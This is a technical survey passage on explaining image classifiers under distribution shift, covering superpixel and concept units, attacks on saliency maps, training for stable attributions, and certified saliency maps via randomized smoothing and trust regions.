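### Superpixels, concepts and dictionary features

ROPE works with a modest number of columns that mean the same thing for everyone. Researchers have tried to recover this advantage for images and neural networks by changing the units of the explanation:

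| Unit | Number | Same meaning across inputs? | Main source of added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpixel | Often dozens per image | No | Changes within a patch |
| Concept | As many as the analyst names | Yes, if the labels are right | Wrong or missing labels |
| Dictionary feature | Often tens of thousands | Partly | Imperfect reconstruction |

To see how much error this adds, let $u$ be the description of an image $x$ in the new units, $\hat x$ the image rebuilt from that description, and $g$ the surrogate. Then

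$$|f(x)-g(u)|\le|f(x)-f(\hat x)|+|f(\hat x)-g(u)|.$$

Fitting $g$ better reduces only the second term on the right. The first term is the error introduced by using the units, and a worst-case guarantee for $g$ doesn't cover it. For a dictionary, the same inequality applies to the hidden activity instead of the image.

Superpixels can make a worst-case fit much easier. If the two pixels in the earlier example form one superpixel, brightening it by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4, whichever pixel is brighter. A single weight of 4 is therefore exact throughout the neighbourhood, and the gradients no longer conflict. However, the explanation can't show the effect of changing one pixel alone.

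LIME's superpixels, however, can only be visible or hidden. Han and colleagues object that fitting a model with such inputs to a network that takes continuous ones "is not true function approximation". For example, raising a picture's contrast by 20% leaves every superpixel visible, so the surrogate must predict the same output as for the original. Superpixels also don't correspond from one image to the next, so Dhurandhar and colleagues could not test whether a superpixel explanation of one photograph applied to similar ones. The comparisons above therefore use pixels.

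Concepts such as "striped" or "has wings" do carry over. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model translates a trained network's activations into concepts and predicts the label from those. If people haven't labelled the concepts, the researcher has to train it on approximate labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that errors in these labels do no harm if they are unrelated to the activations, which means that

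$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,a(x)^\top\bigr]=0,$$

where $\tilde c$ is the approximate label, $c^*$ the correct one and $a$ the activations.

The errors cancel only on average over a population, so a distribution shift can stop them from cancelling. Suppose an activation is $-1$, 0 or 1 equally often, with label errors of 0.1, $-0.2$ and 0.1 respectively. The average of the error times the activation is zero. If the second hospital's scans give only activations of 0 and 1, equally often and with the same errors, the average is 0.05. A concept model that was faithful at the first hospital may therefore need refitting at the second, even if the labels are no less accurate there.

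Dictionary features don't need labels, but there are too many of them to read like the columns of a table. The dictionaries for GPT-2 Small have 32 features for each of the 768 dimensions of a layer, or 24,576 in total, and the one for Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000. Only a few are active for any one input, so a local explanation is manageable. But a feature's effect can change when the dictionary is adapted, so a name someone gave it before the shift may no longer fit. For one prompt whose next word was "American", the three features in the explanation originally pointed slightly away from words for nationalities, with a total score of $-0.55$. After GAE adjusted the decoder, the same features at the same strengths pointed towards those words, with a score of 1.39.

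In a table, the columns serve both as the parts of the explanation and as the things that shift. For images, an analyst can use superpixels for the explanation and settings such as contrast for the shift. Suppose a hospital expects the contrast of its scans to vary. It could take one scan at 21 levels of contrast, make the same 500 masked copies at each level, and choose the superpixel weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise the largest error across the levels:

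$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{j\le 21}\ \frac1{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\bigl(f(x_{ij})-w^\top z_i-b\bigr)^2.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is masked copy $i$ at contrast level $j$, and $z_i$ records which superpixels are visible. This takes 10,500 runs of the network and no gradients. The fit is a convex problem, so standard software can find the best weights. The remaining error at the worst contrast level shows whether one map is good enough for the whole range, but only for that scan and for shifts that don't move the patient's anatomy.

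## Training networks whose saliency maps stay stable

When even the best worst-case fit has a large error, a developer who is still training the network can change it so that its maps vary less. Most researchers who work on robust saliency maps have done this. They usually aim for stability, which doesn't ensure that the maps stay faithful when the images shift.

### Same prediction, different map

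This research grew out of attacks on saliency maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which appeared at a conference in 2019, looked for the small perturbation that changes a map most without changing the predicted class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\bigl(m_f(x),\,m_f(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{with the same predicted class.}$$

They used three measures of change, $D$. One lowers the ranking of the pixels that were originally most important, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third concentrates the attributions in a region the attacker chooses. In their examples, no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could not see the difference and the class stayed the same, but the bright parts of the gradient and Integrated Gradients maps moved to clearly irrelevant areas. The researchers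 worried that such a map could mislead a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy.

A network can keep the same class and still lose a lot of confidence. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, therefore required all the outputs to stay nearly the same. They also aimed for a particular map, $m_{\text{target}}$, by minimising

$$\|m_f(x')-m_{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2.$$

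They used this method to give a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and to produce another map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six saliency methods. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's photograph of a bull mastiff, whose map changed while the network's confidence hardly moved, was evidently not a rare case.

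These are worst cases, because the perturbations are chosen to damage a map as much as possible, unlike the changes a new scanner introduces. The attacks show that a map can change without any change in the prediction, but not how often this happens when a hospital replaces its equipment.

### Curvature

The gradient map changes when the network's slopes change, and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the network's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, describes how fast they do. For a small perturbation,

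$$\nabla f(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f(x)+H\delta.$$

The length of $H\delta$ is at most $\lambda\|\delta\|$, where $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $H$. Even an invisible perturbation can have a large $\|\delta\|$. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 8/255 gives $\|\delta\| \approx 12.2$, while changing only one gives 0.03. An attacker can also choose $\delta$ so that the pixels' effects on the output cancel, leaving the prediction unchanged.

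The network that outputs the brighter of two pixels shows what happens at a sharp corner. It can be written with one ReLU unit as

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Take the images $(0.51,\,0.49)$ and $(0.49,\,0.51)$, and replace ReLU with softplus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which is smoother for smaller $\beta$:

| Activation | Output for both images | Gradient, first image | Gradient, second image | Change in gradient |
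|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | $(1,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1)$ | 1.41 |
| Softplus, $\beta=100$ | 0.51 | $(0.88,\,0.12)$ | $(0.12,\,0.88)$ | 1.08 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.57 | $(0.55,\,0.45)$ | $(0.45,\,0.55)$ | 0.14 |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | 1.19 | $(0.505,\,0.495)$ | $(0.495,\,0.505)$ | 0.01 |

For $\beta=10$, the Hessian near these images is about 2.5 times the matrix with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Multiplying it by the perturbation $(-0.02,\,0.02)$ gives $(-0.1,\,0.1)$, which matches the change in the table. For ReLU, the formula fails because the gradient jumps at the corner.

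Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version for softplus networks whose gradient never gets too short. If two nearby images have the same output, their gradient maps, each scaled to length 1, differ by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between the images. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and the distance is measured along the curved surface of images with that output. On a very curved surface, this route can be much longer than the straight line, so two almost identical images can still have very different maps.

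They suggest leaving the trained network unchanged and computing only the map from a softplus copy, with $\beta$ around 1. In their experiments, this recovered the original map from a manipulated image. They prove that, for a network with one layer, the method gives the same result as SmoothGrad with a certain kind of noise. It needs one gradient calculation, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. In the two-pixel example with $\beta=1$, the map hardly moves, but the copy's output is 1.19 and the original's is 0.51, so the map describes a noticeably different function.

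### Robust Attribution Regularization

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, made stability part of training. Ordinary training minimises a loss $\ell$, which is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. They added a penalty for the worst change in attribution near each training image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\bigl\|\text{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\bigr\|_1\Bigr].$$

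Here $\text{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ is Integrated Gradients with the original image $x$ as the baseline. It divides the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the pixels. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of these shares.

Unlike ordinary adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst nearby image, this method penalises the absolute values of the pixels' shares. Integrated Gradients is complete, so the signed shares add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. If the penalty used this signed sum with $\lambda=1$, the objective would be exactly that of adversarial training. But shares of $+3$ and $-3$ for two pixels would then cancel, and the network could change which pixels it relies on without any penalty, whereas absolute values give a penalty of 6.

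The objective has the same minimax form as the one that Lakkaraju and colleagues use in ROPE, but almost every part of it has a different role:

| Part | ROPE | Robust Attribution Regularization |
|---|---|---|
| What the fit adjusts | The explanation | The network's weights |
| What stays fixed | The black box | The saliency method |
| Permitted changes | A limited total change, mostly in a few features | A small change in every pixel |
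| What the worst case measures | Disagreement between explanation and black box | How much attribution moves |
| Correct output after the change | Whatever the black box outputs there | The original label |
| How to make the worst-case term zero | Match the black box on every permitted input | Ignore the image |

The last row matters most. A network that gives every image the same output has a penalty of zero, so only the ordinary loss stops training from producing such a network. In ROPE, by contrast, an explanation that ignores the input has a large error unless the black box also ignores the input.

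In ROPE, the average of the individual worst cases is only an upper bound on the worst case for a shift of the whole population. Chen and colleagues define shifts so that each image can move separately. They prove that the two quantities are then equal if a penalty on movement replaces the fixed limit.

In practice, each training step first searches for the worst $x'$ by repeatedly moving uphill, and then adjusts the weights. Both parts need second derivatives. The researchers tested two versions against ordinary and adversarial training. IG-NORM is the objective above, and IG-SUM-NORM adds the attribution penalty to adversarial training. They then attacked the Integrated Gradients maps with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues and counted how many of the most important pixels were still at the top. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images and then this overlap, both in per cent:

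| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2, 47 | 98.4, 63 | 98.7, 71 | 98.3, 72 |
| Clothes | 90.9, 39 | 85.7, 46 | 85.1, 59 | 85.4, 72 |
| Traffic signs | 98.6, 54 | 97.6, 69 | 97.0, 75 | 95.7, 74 |
| Flowers | 86.8, 8 | 83.8, 56 | 85.3, 65 | 82.4, 66 |

For flowers, only 8% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after the attack on the ordinary network, compared with 66% with IG-SUM-NORM. Adversarial training alone raised the figure to 56%, so most of the gain came without any attribution penalty. Accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points for clothes, although Chen and colleagues call the loss very small. They also write that their networks' maps are consistently more stable than those of adversarially trained networks. This holds for the overlap in top pixels, but on their other measure, the correlation between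 the rankings of all pixels before and after the attack, IG-NORM is slightly worse than adversarial training for clothes and flowers.

The researchers acknowledge that they could not minimise the penalty properly. When training on digits stopped, the ordinary loss was about 1 and the attribution penalty was still between 10 and 20. Training became unstable with deeper networks, and the researchers suspect the second derivatives are the cause. The same objective may therefore give better results with a better optimiser.

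### Aligning the gradient with the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, started from an observation about adversarially trained networks, whose gradient maps tend to look like the image. Their method trains for this resemblance directly. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the correct class's score, then

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)=\bigl[g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\bigr]-\bigl[g(x)-x\bigr]+\delta.$$

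Each bracket is the difference between a gradient and its image. The triangle inequality therefore bounds the change in the map by twice the largest such difference in the neighbourhood, plus the size of the perturbation. If the gradient always stays close to the image, similar images have similar maps.

The training loss replaces this distance with $d(g,x)=1-\cos(g,x)$, which ignores the lengths of the vectors. It also involves the wrong class with the highest score, whose gradient is $g^{*}$:

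$$L=\log\bigl(1+\exp(d(g,x)-d(g^{*},x))\bigr).$$

The loss is low when the correct class's gradient looks more like the image than the wrong class's does. As in adversarial training, each step first finds the nearby image with the highest loss. These are the results in the same format as before:

| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.3, 40 | 87.3, 69 | 89.8, 93 |
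| House numbers | 95.7, 60 | 92.8, 40 | 95.5, 61 |
| Traffic signs | 99.4, 69 | 98.4, 86 | 98.5, 92 |
| Flowers | 93.9, 38 | 92.6, 81 | 93.2, 80 |

Alignment greatly improves stability for CIFAR-10 but lowers accuracy by 5.4 points. It has almost no effect for house numbers, and for flowers it does no better than adversarial training on this measure. The paper also lists the flower results of Robust Attribution Regularization, 65% and 66%, next to its own 80%. That comparison isn't fair, because the ordinary networks in the two studies already had different overlaps, 8% and 38%.

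Making the gradient resemble the image may also be a poor goal. If the two pointed in exactly the same direction throughout a neighbourhood, changes at right angles to the image wouldn't affect the score, so the score could depend only on the sum of the squared pixel values, a measure of overall brightness. The classification loss keeps training from going that far, and Singh and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they gave alignment more weight.

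Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, point out the more practical problem that alignment pulls attributions towards bright pixels, because they have large values. If the object is darker than its surroundings, or there is a bright patch elsewhere, the training moves attributions away from the object. Many things a doctor looks for in a scan are darker than the surrounding tissue.

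They also criticise Robust Attribution Regularization for penalising a change in an unimportant pixel as much as an equal change in an important one. Their method gives important pixels more weight. It also trains the network to concentrate the correct class's map on a few pixels and to spread the map of the most likely wrong class evenly. They report gains of roughly 3% to 9% in stability over both earlier methods. Concentrated maps suit photographs of single objects, but a network that diagnoses a disease affecting the whole lung ought to have a spread-out map.

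Singh and colleagues also measured accuracy on shifted images, using CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage. By a simple average of their figures, accuracy rose from 75.1% with ordinary training to 82.3% with alignment. Most of the gain came from images with noise or glass blur. With Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 49% to 85%, but in simulated fog it fell from 92% to 71%, and with altered contrast from 88% to 57%. This network would be a good choice for the second hospital if its scanner is noisier, but a bad one if the scanner mainly changes the contrast.

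### The learning rate

Penalizing attributions adds a lot of computation to training because every step involves extra derivatives. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026), Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour showed that a higher learning rate can have much the same effect without that extra computation.

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Suppose the loss has constant curvature $h$ near a minimum. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$, so if $\eta h$ is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the last. Training therefore cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, or 5 at a rate of 0.4. This is why high learning rates restrict training to flatter minima.

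This is curvature with respect to the weights, but a saliency map's stability depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. The two are related because the first layer multiplies weights by pixel values, so a network that reacts little to small changes in one tends to react little to small changes in the other. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, on average and up to approximation, raising the learning rate does not increase the largest eigenvalue of the pixel Hessian. The proof assumes that training is close to convergence, that the loss is smooth, and that a ratio comparing the activity in the layers with the size and sensitivity of their weights doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

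They trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on a small set of ImageNet photographs called Imagenette. Sensitivity is the largest change an attack could cause in the gradient map, scaled to a length of 1, minus a penalty if the outputs changed too:

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
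| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations added afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

If the outputs stayed the same, a sensitivity of 0.61 would mean that the attack turned the map by about 36 degrees, and a sensitivity of 0.10 would mean about 6 degrees. Training with the high learning rate does as well as training with the explicit penalty, which takes about four times as long and is only one point more accurate. The researchers used different learning rates for different parts of the transformer.

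The ordinary ResNet-50 was 6 points less accurate than the same network trained with a higher learning rate, so its learning rate was probably not the best for accuracy either. A developer who tunes the learning rate may already have most of the benefit.

The last row shows a risk of smoothing after training. Dombrowski and colleagues never proposed classifying images with the softplus copy, but if its accuracy is only 10%, the same as guessing, even a perfectly stable saliency map of it reveals little about the original network.

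The gains often do not carry over to attention maps, which many people use to explain transformers. An attention map shows the weights by which a transformer relates patches, and the softmax function makes these weights positive and sum to 1. With two patches, an attack could in principle change the weights from $(1,\,0)$ to $(0,\,1)$, a distance of 1.41. If both weights had to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest possible change would be 0.28. The stability of an attention map therefore depends on how evenly the network has to spread its attention. Mehrpanah and colleagues find that high learning rates allow attention to become more concentrated, so the high learning rates that stabilise gradient maps can make attention maps less stable.

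When the researchers replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, a high learning rate stabilised the attention maps as well. This worked well with only some activation functions, and developers who make the change cannot reuse the weights of existing transformers. The researchers trained everything from scratch on small datasets and left full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work.

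### Training the network where to look

A saliency map can be stable and still highlight the background, such as the snow behind a wolf. Two methods from 2026 also try to control which parts of the image the network uses, and both papers report accuracy on shifted test sets.

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) introduced EGAT, which combines adversarial training with penalties for changes in the Grad-CAM map and for differences between that map and a guide that marks where the network should look. Because drawing guides by hand takes a lot of work, EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the photograph. This brings back the problem with dark objects, since the brightest parts of the copy may not belong to the object. A further term trains the network on blends of two images of the same class.

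The researchers trained networks on one collection of photographs and tested them on another with the same five kinds of object. Using four collections gave 12 combinations. EGAT beat ordinary training in 11 of them, with an average accuracy of 65.9% compared with 61.5% for ordinary training. IG-NORM, the 2019 method, averaged 62.6%, so penalizing attributions alone helped very little.

EGAT also had the best average rank among the six methods, but that ranking is doubtful. For three pairs of collections, two rivals, DRE and SGDrop, each have the same accuracy when the training and test collections are swapped. For example, DRE scores 34.75% in both directions for one pair. This is very unlikely to happen by chance three times for two methods, and a copying error seems more plausible.

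The paper claims that EGAT is provably more stable than adversarial training when the background changes. The proof bounds the change in the output by the network's sensitivity to the background and the curvature of its output, but doesn't show that EGAT reduces either. The researchers also acknowledge that maps can be unreliable guides in cluttered scenes, and that forcing explanations to stay the same may hurt when a class has different telltale features in different places. Guides drawn by people worked much better than greyscale copies, raising accuracy on one shifted collection from 46.6% to 56.8%.

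In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) objected that making Grad-CAM maps agree is pointless if they don't show what the network used. Their method finds important regions by testing them on the network. It divides the image into 16 regions and adds them to a blank canvas one at a time, each time choosing the region that best supports the prediction, until the predicted class scores 0.7. Then it flips or otherwise transforms the image and, during training, penalizes the network if the corresponding regions aren't chosen in the same order. It applies this penalty only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area.

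They fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on six shifted sets, including sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses. They also retested EGAT and GC, an older method that makes gradient-based maps agree:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on six shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.2% | 34.5% |
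| EGAT | 78.8% | 33.8% |
| GC | 82.5% | 37.1% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 82.6% | 38.1% |

The new method is the most accurate on all six sets. EGAT does worse than the pretrained network on nine of the paper's eleven tests. This casts more doubt on EGAT, although its inventors developed it for a convolutional network.

The results for GC weaken the idea that stable explanations are the reason accuracy improves under shift. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, Jiao and colleagues measured how much the important regions overlap before and after a horizontal flip. Their method raised the score from 0.14 to 0.27, while GC left it at 0.14 but still achieved about two thirds of their method's gain on the shifted sets. The measure also favours their method, because it finds the important regions with the same search used in training. When the researchers used gradient-based maps instead, the improvement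 in locating objects was mixed.

The losses in accuracy were small. The 100-class network lost 0.28 points. For two convolutional networks, accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose by an average of 0.55 and 0.33 points, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.12 and 0.30. The second network did slightly worse on crops and rotations, and the researchers acknowledge that the gains are uneven. The paper still contains drafting notes, including a reminder to verify the name of one of its measures, so it needs more checking.

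### Questions about the deployed network

Saliency maps made after retraining explain the new network rather than the original. If a hospital wants to know why its network classified a scan as malignant last week, it can't find out from a map of a retrained network, because the new network may have reached its prediction differently. The new network might even have stopped using the marker in the corner of the X-ray, and then its maps wouldn't show the fault that the hospital needs to find. A hospital that bought its network may also lack the weights or training images needed to retrain it.

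A developer who has not yet released a network can reasonably prefer a version that is easier to explain. A good reason to prefer a smoother network is that its gradient map holds over a larger neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues gave a weaker reason in 2019, arguing that stable attributions need not be correct but that a network with "brittle attribution can never be trusted". That claim goes too far, because the gradient of the brighter-pixel network is brittle and still exactly right for small enough changes.

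Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, make this precise. Let $x'$ be the nearest image that the network puts in a different class, and suppose the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance between $x$ and $x'$. Then

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x'-x\|.$$

With a small $\lambda$, the map at $x$ also describes the network at the point where its decision changes, which is often what people want to know. On ImageNet, the average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for an adversarially trained one. Part of the difference may be because adversarial training makes gradients smaller.

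Wang and colleagues also propose Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, which can be used on an existing network. It replaces the black baseline of Integrated Gradients with the nearest image that the network assigns to a different class. Finding the exact nearest image is intractable, so they run several attacks and use the closest image that any of them finds. The resulting maps are sharper than those of ordinary Integrated Gradients and concentrate more on the labelled object, even for networks without special training. This greater overlap with the object suggests a better explanation only if the network uses the object to classify the image.

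A developer could also keep the more accurate network for predictions and use the retrained one for the maps. The retrained network would then be a very complicated surrogate for the first. The developer would have to measure how often the two agree on the second hospital's scans, and even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they use the same parts of the image.

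## Certificates for saliency maps

Training can make a network's saliency maps more stable, but researchers usually measure the improvement with a few known attacks, and a better attack might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no input perturbation below a stated size can change a given output, whatever attack produces it. The guarantee depends on the output chosen, which can be a measure of the whole map, the label of one pixel or the list of neurons behind a concept.

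### One number per image

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, trace the first certificates for saliency maps to a 2019 method that guaranteed a minimum overlap between the most important pixels before and after a perturbation. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, instead limit the angle between the maps before and after the perturbation. They average the maps of all images in a ball of radius $r$ around the original in pixel space. If the image moves by $\epsilon$, the ball moves with it. Images in the overlap between the old and new balls count towards both averages, so only the images outside it can make the averages differ.

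Let $h$ be the averaged map, $M$ the greatest possible length of a single map, $V_S$ the volume of a ball, and $V_U$ the volume of the parts that lie in only one of the two balls. The average can then change by at most $a=MV_U/V_S$, and the theorem puts the cosine similarity of the two averaged maps at no less than

$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2+a^2}}.$$

This formula slightly overstates the similarity. It assumes the change is at right angles to $h$, but a change that also shortens the map can turn it further. The safe limit is $\sqrt{1-a^2/\|h\|^2}$ when $a$ is less than $\|h\|$. If $a$ is half the length of $h$, that is 0.87 instead of 0.89. The error is serious when the balls don't overlap, because the second map could then be the exact reverse of the first while the formula still gives a positive similarity. In high dimensions, the overlap shrinks quickly as the balls move apart. For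 a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving the ball by 1% of its radius leaves an overlap of about 5%.

A single number per image also has limited use. A guaranteed overlap of 80% might still leave out the pixels over a tumour. Distances between maps can mislead too. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares two altered maps of one image. The map closer to the original kept only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one kept 92%.

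### A vote on every pixel

Anani and colleagues certify pixels one at a time. They use randomised smoothing, which researchers developed to certify classifiers. In its original form, it adds random noise to an image many times and takes the class that the network predicts most often. For a saliency map, the procedure is as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in the image, and compute the saliency map of the noisy copy.
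2. Label the $K$% of pixels with the highest attributions "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Repeat this for $n$ noisy copies and count the labels that each pixel receives.
4. If the counts show with high confidence that a pixel would get the same label in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies, certify that label. Otherwise abstain, and colour the pixel grey.
5. Read off the radius, $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$.

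Here $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The usual settings are $\sigma=0.15$, $\tau=0.75$ and $n=100$, so the radius is $0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. If a share $p$ of the original cloud gives a pixel the label "important", the share in the moved cloud is at least

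$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Bigr).$$

When $p=\tau$ and $\|\delta\|=R$, this equals one half. A certified label therefore keeps its majority whenever $\|\delta\|<R$, for any network and any saliency method.

The theorem as printed is slightly too strong, because it also guarantees that the pixel would pass the threshold again after the move. A pixel that is important in 76% of noisy copies could drop to 52% when the image moves by 0.10. The majority label would stay the same, but a hospital that repeated the procedure on the new image might see a grey pixel.

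The radius depends only on $\sigma$ and $\tau$, so it is the same for every image and every saliency method, but the number of certified pixels varies. Because 100 copies are only a sample, a pixel needs more than 75% agreement to get a certificate. To keep the chance of any error among 50,176 pixels below 0.1%, it needs the same label in about 96 of the 100 copies. At $\tau = 0.95$, no method could certify any pixel. A pixel with a true share of 95% would get the same label in all 100 copies 0.6% of the time, so 100 copies are too few to prove a larger share within that error limit.

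The certificate also covers labels but not scores, so an important pixel's attribution could double without changing its label. A certified limit on how much the map itself can change was still an open direction in July 2026, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

### Twelve methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues compared 12 saliency methods on four convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 100 ImageNet photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence. They used each method to score the pixels directly, and also to score the cells of the network's last spatial layer, stretching those scores to the size of the image.

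They measured localisation, faithfulness, and the share of pixels certified as either important or unimportant. For localisation, they put four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, explained one class, and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell in the correct quarter, which would be 25% by chance. For faithfulness, they deleted the certified important pixels and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell.

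Two methods did well on all three when scoring pixels directly. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network according to fixed rules. The other is RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the class score high. These are the main results for ResNet-18:

| Method | What it scores | Pixels certified | Location of certified important pixels |
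|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Pixels | Most of any method | Almost all in the correct quarter at $K=10$ |
| LRP | Pixels | Second most | Almost all in the correct quarter at $K=10$ |
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients | Pixels | Almost none | Mostly correct, but few pixels |
| Grad-CAM | Last layer | Many | Almost all in the correct quarter at $K=10$ |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Last layer | Most of any method | No better than chance |

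The last row shows why the share of certified pixels means little by itself. At the last layer of ResNet-18, these two methods produce nearly the same grid pattern for every image, so noise hardly affects them. In some of the grid tests, every pixel was certified as unimportant. Deleting the two methods' certified pixels still made the network's confidence collapse, even though those pixels were in the wrong places. The researchers suspect that deleting a grid pattern disrupts the network whatever is underneath, which is the familiar problem with masking.

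Every method certified more pixels at the last layer than at the input. Last-layer maps are coarse, so they have fewer independent parts that noise could reorder. RISE's masks are coarse too, since they start as 6-by-6 grids. RISE also had the best balance on the transformer, where Grad-CAM and its relatives did poorly and the researchers did not test LRP. But one RISE map takes 6,000 runs of the network, so a certified map from 100 noisy copies takes 600,000.

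### How far a radius of 0.10 reaches

For a photograph, 0.10 is a very short distance. The comparison below is an illustration and not a result from the paper. It assumes pixel values from 0 to 1 and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image by

$$0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx38.8,$$

nearly 400 times the certified radius. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness per value, and changes of even one level soon exceed the radius:

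| Change to the image | Distance |
|---|---|
| One value changes by 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 650 values change by one level | 0.10 |
| Every value changes by one level | 1.5 |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 38.8 |
| Typical noise added during certification | 58.2 |

Brightening a whole photograph by one level makes no visible difference, but it moves the image 15 times farther than the certificate covers. To cover a brightening of 0.1 with the same threshold, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 57, although the whole range from black to white is 1.

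A certificate has to hold in the worst direction, but each noisy copy moves in its own random direction. Agreement among the copies therefore guarantees very little about a worst-case shift, even when the copies are far from the original. This explains the last row of the table, which may seem puzzling because the noisy copies are farther from the original than the brightened image is.

This certificate therefore gives no guarantee to a hospital with a brighter scanner, but the hospital's maps may not change. For example, if a network's class score were linear in the pixels, its gradient map would be the same for every image, yet the procedure would still give a radius of 0.10 because the radius doesn't depend on the network. The hospital can find out whether its maps change by testing them on shifted images.

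Smoothing can cover larger shifts if the noise has the same form as the shift. *TSS* (2020) points out that changes in brightness, contrast or rotation move an image too far in pixel space for ordinary randomised smoothing. Smoothing can instead randomise the transformation's setting, for example by adding one random amount of brightness to the whole image. The perturbation then has a single dimension, and a brightening of 0.1 has size 0.1 instead of 38.8 in pixel space.

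With this kind of smoothing, *General Lipschitz* (2023) certified correct predictions for 69% of ImageNet test images under any brightness change between −0.4 and 0.4. For a combination of small movements, blur, brightness and contrast, the share fell to 20%. These certificates are for the predicted class, but a researcher could take the same vote on each pixel's label. Random brightness with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.75 would give a radius of 0.20, as long as no values were pushed past black or white. The hospital would still need to know which transformations to expect.

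### Trust regions

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, certify fidelity instead of stability. They keep one explanation and look for the distance at which it stops describing the network, which is much closer to the aim of ROPE. Let $g(x)$ be the network's output and $e(x)$ the output of a surrogate fitted around the original input. The fidelity at $x$ is

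$$1-|g(x)-e(x)|,$$

and the trust region is the largest cube around the original input in which it never falls below a threshold, 0.75 in the main experiments. The half-width $w$ of the cube is the amount by which all features may change at once.

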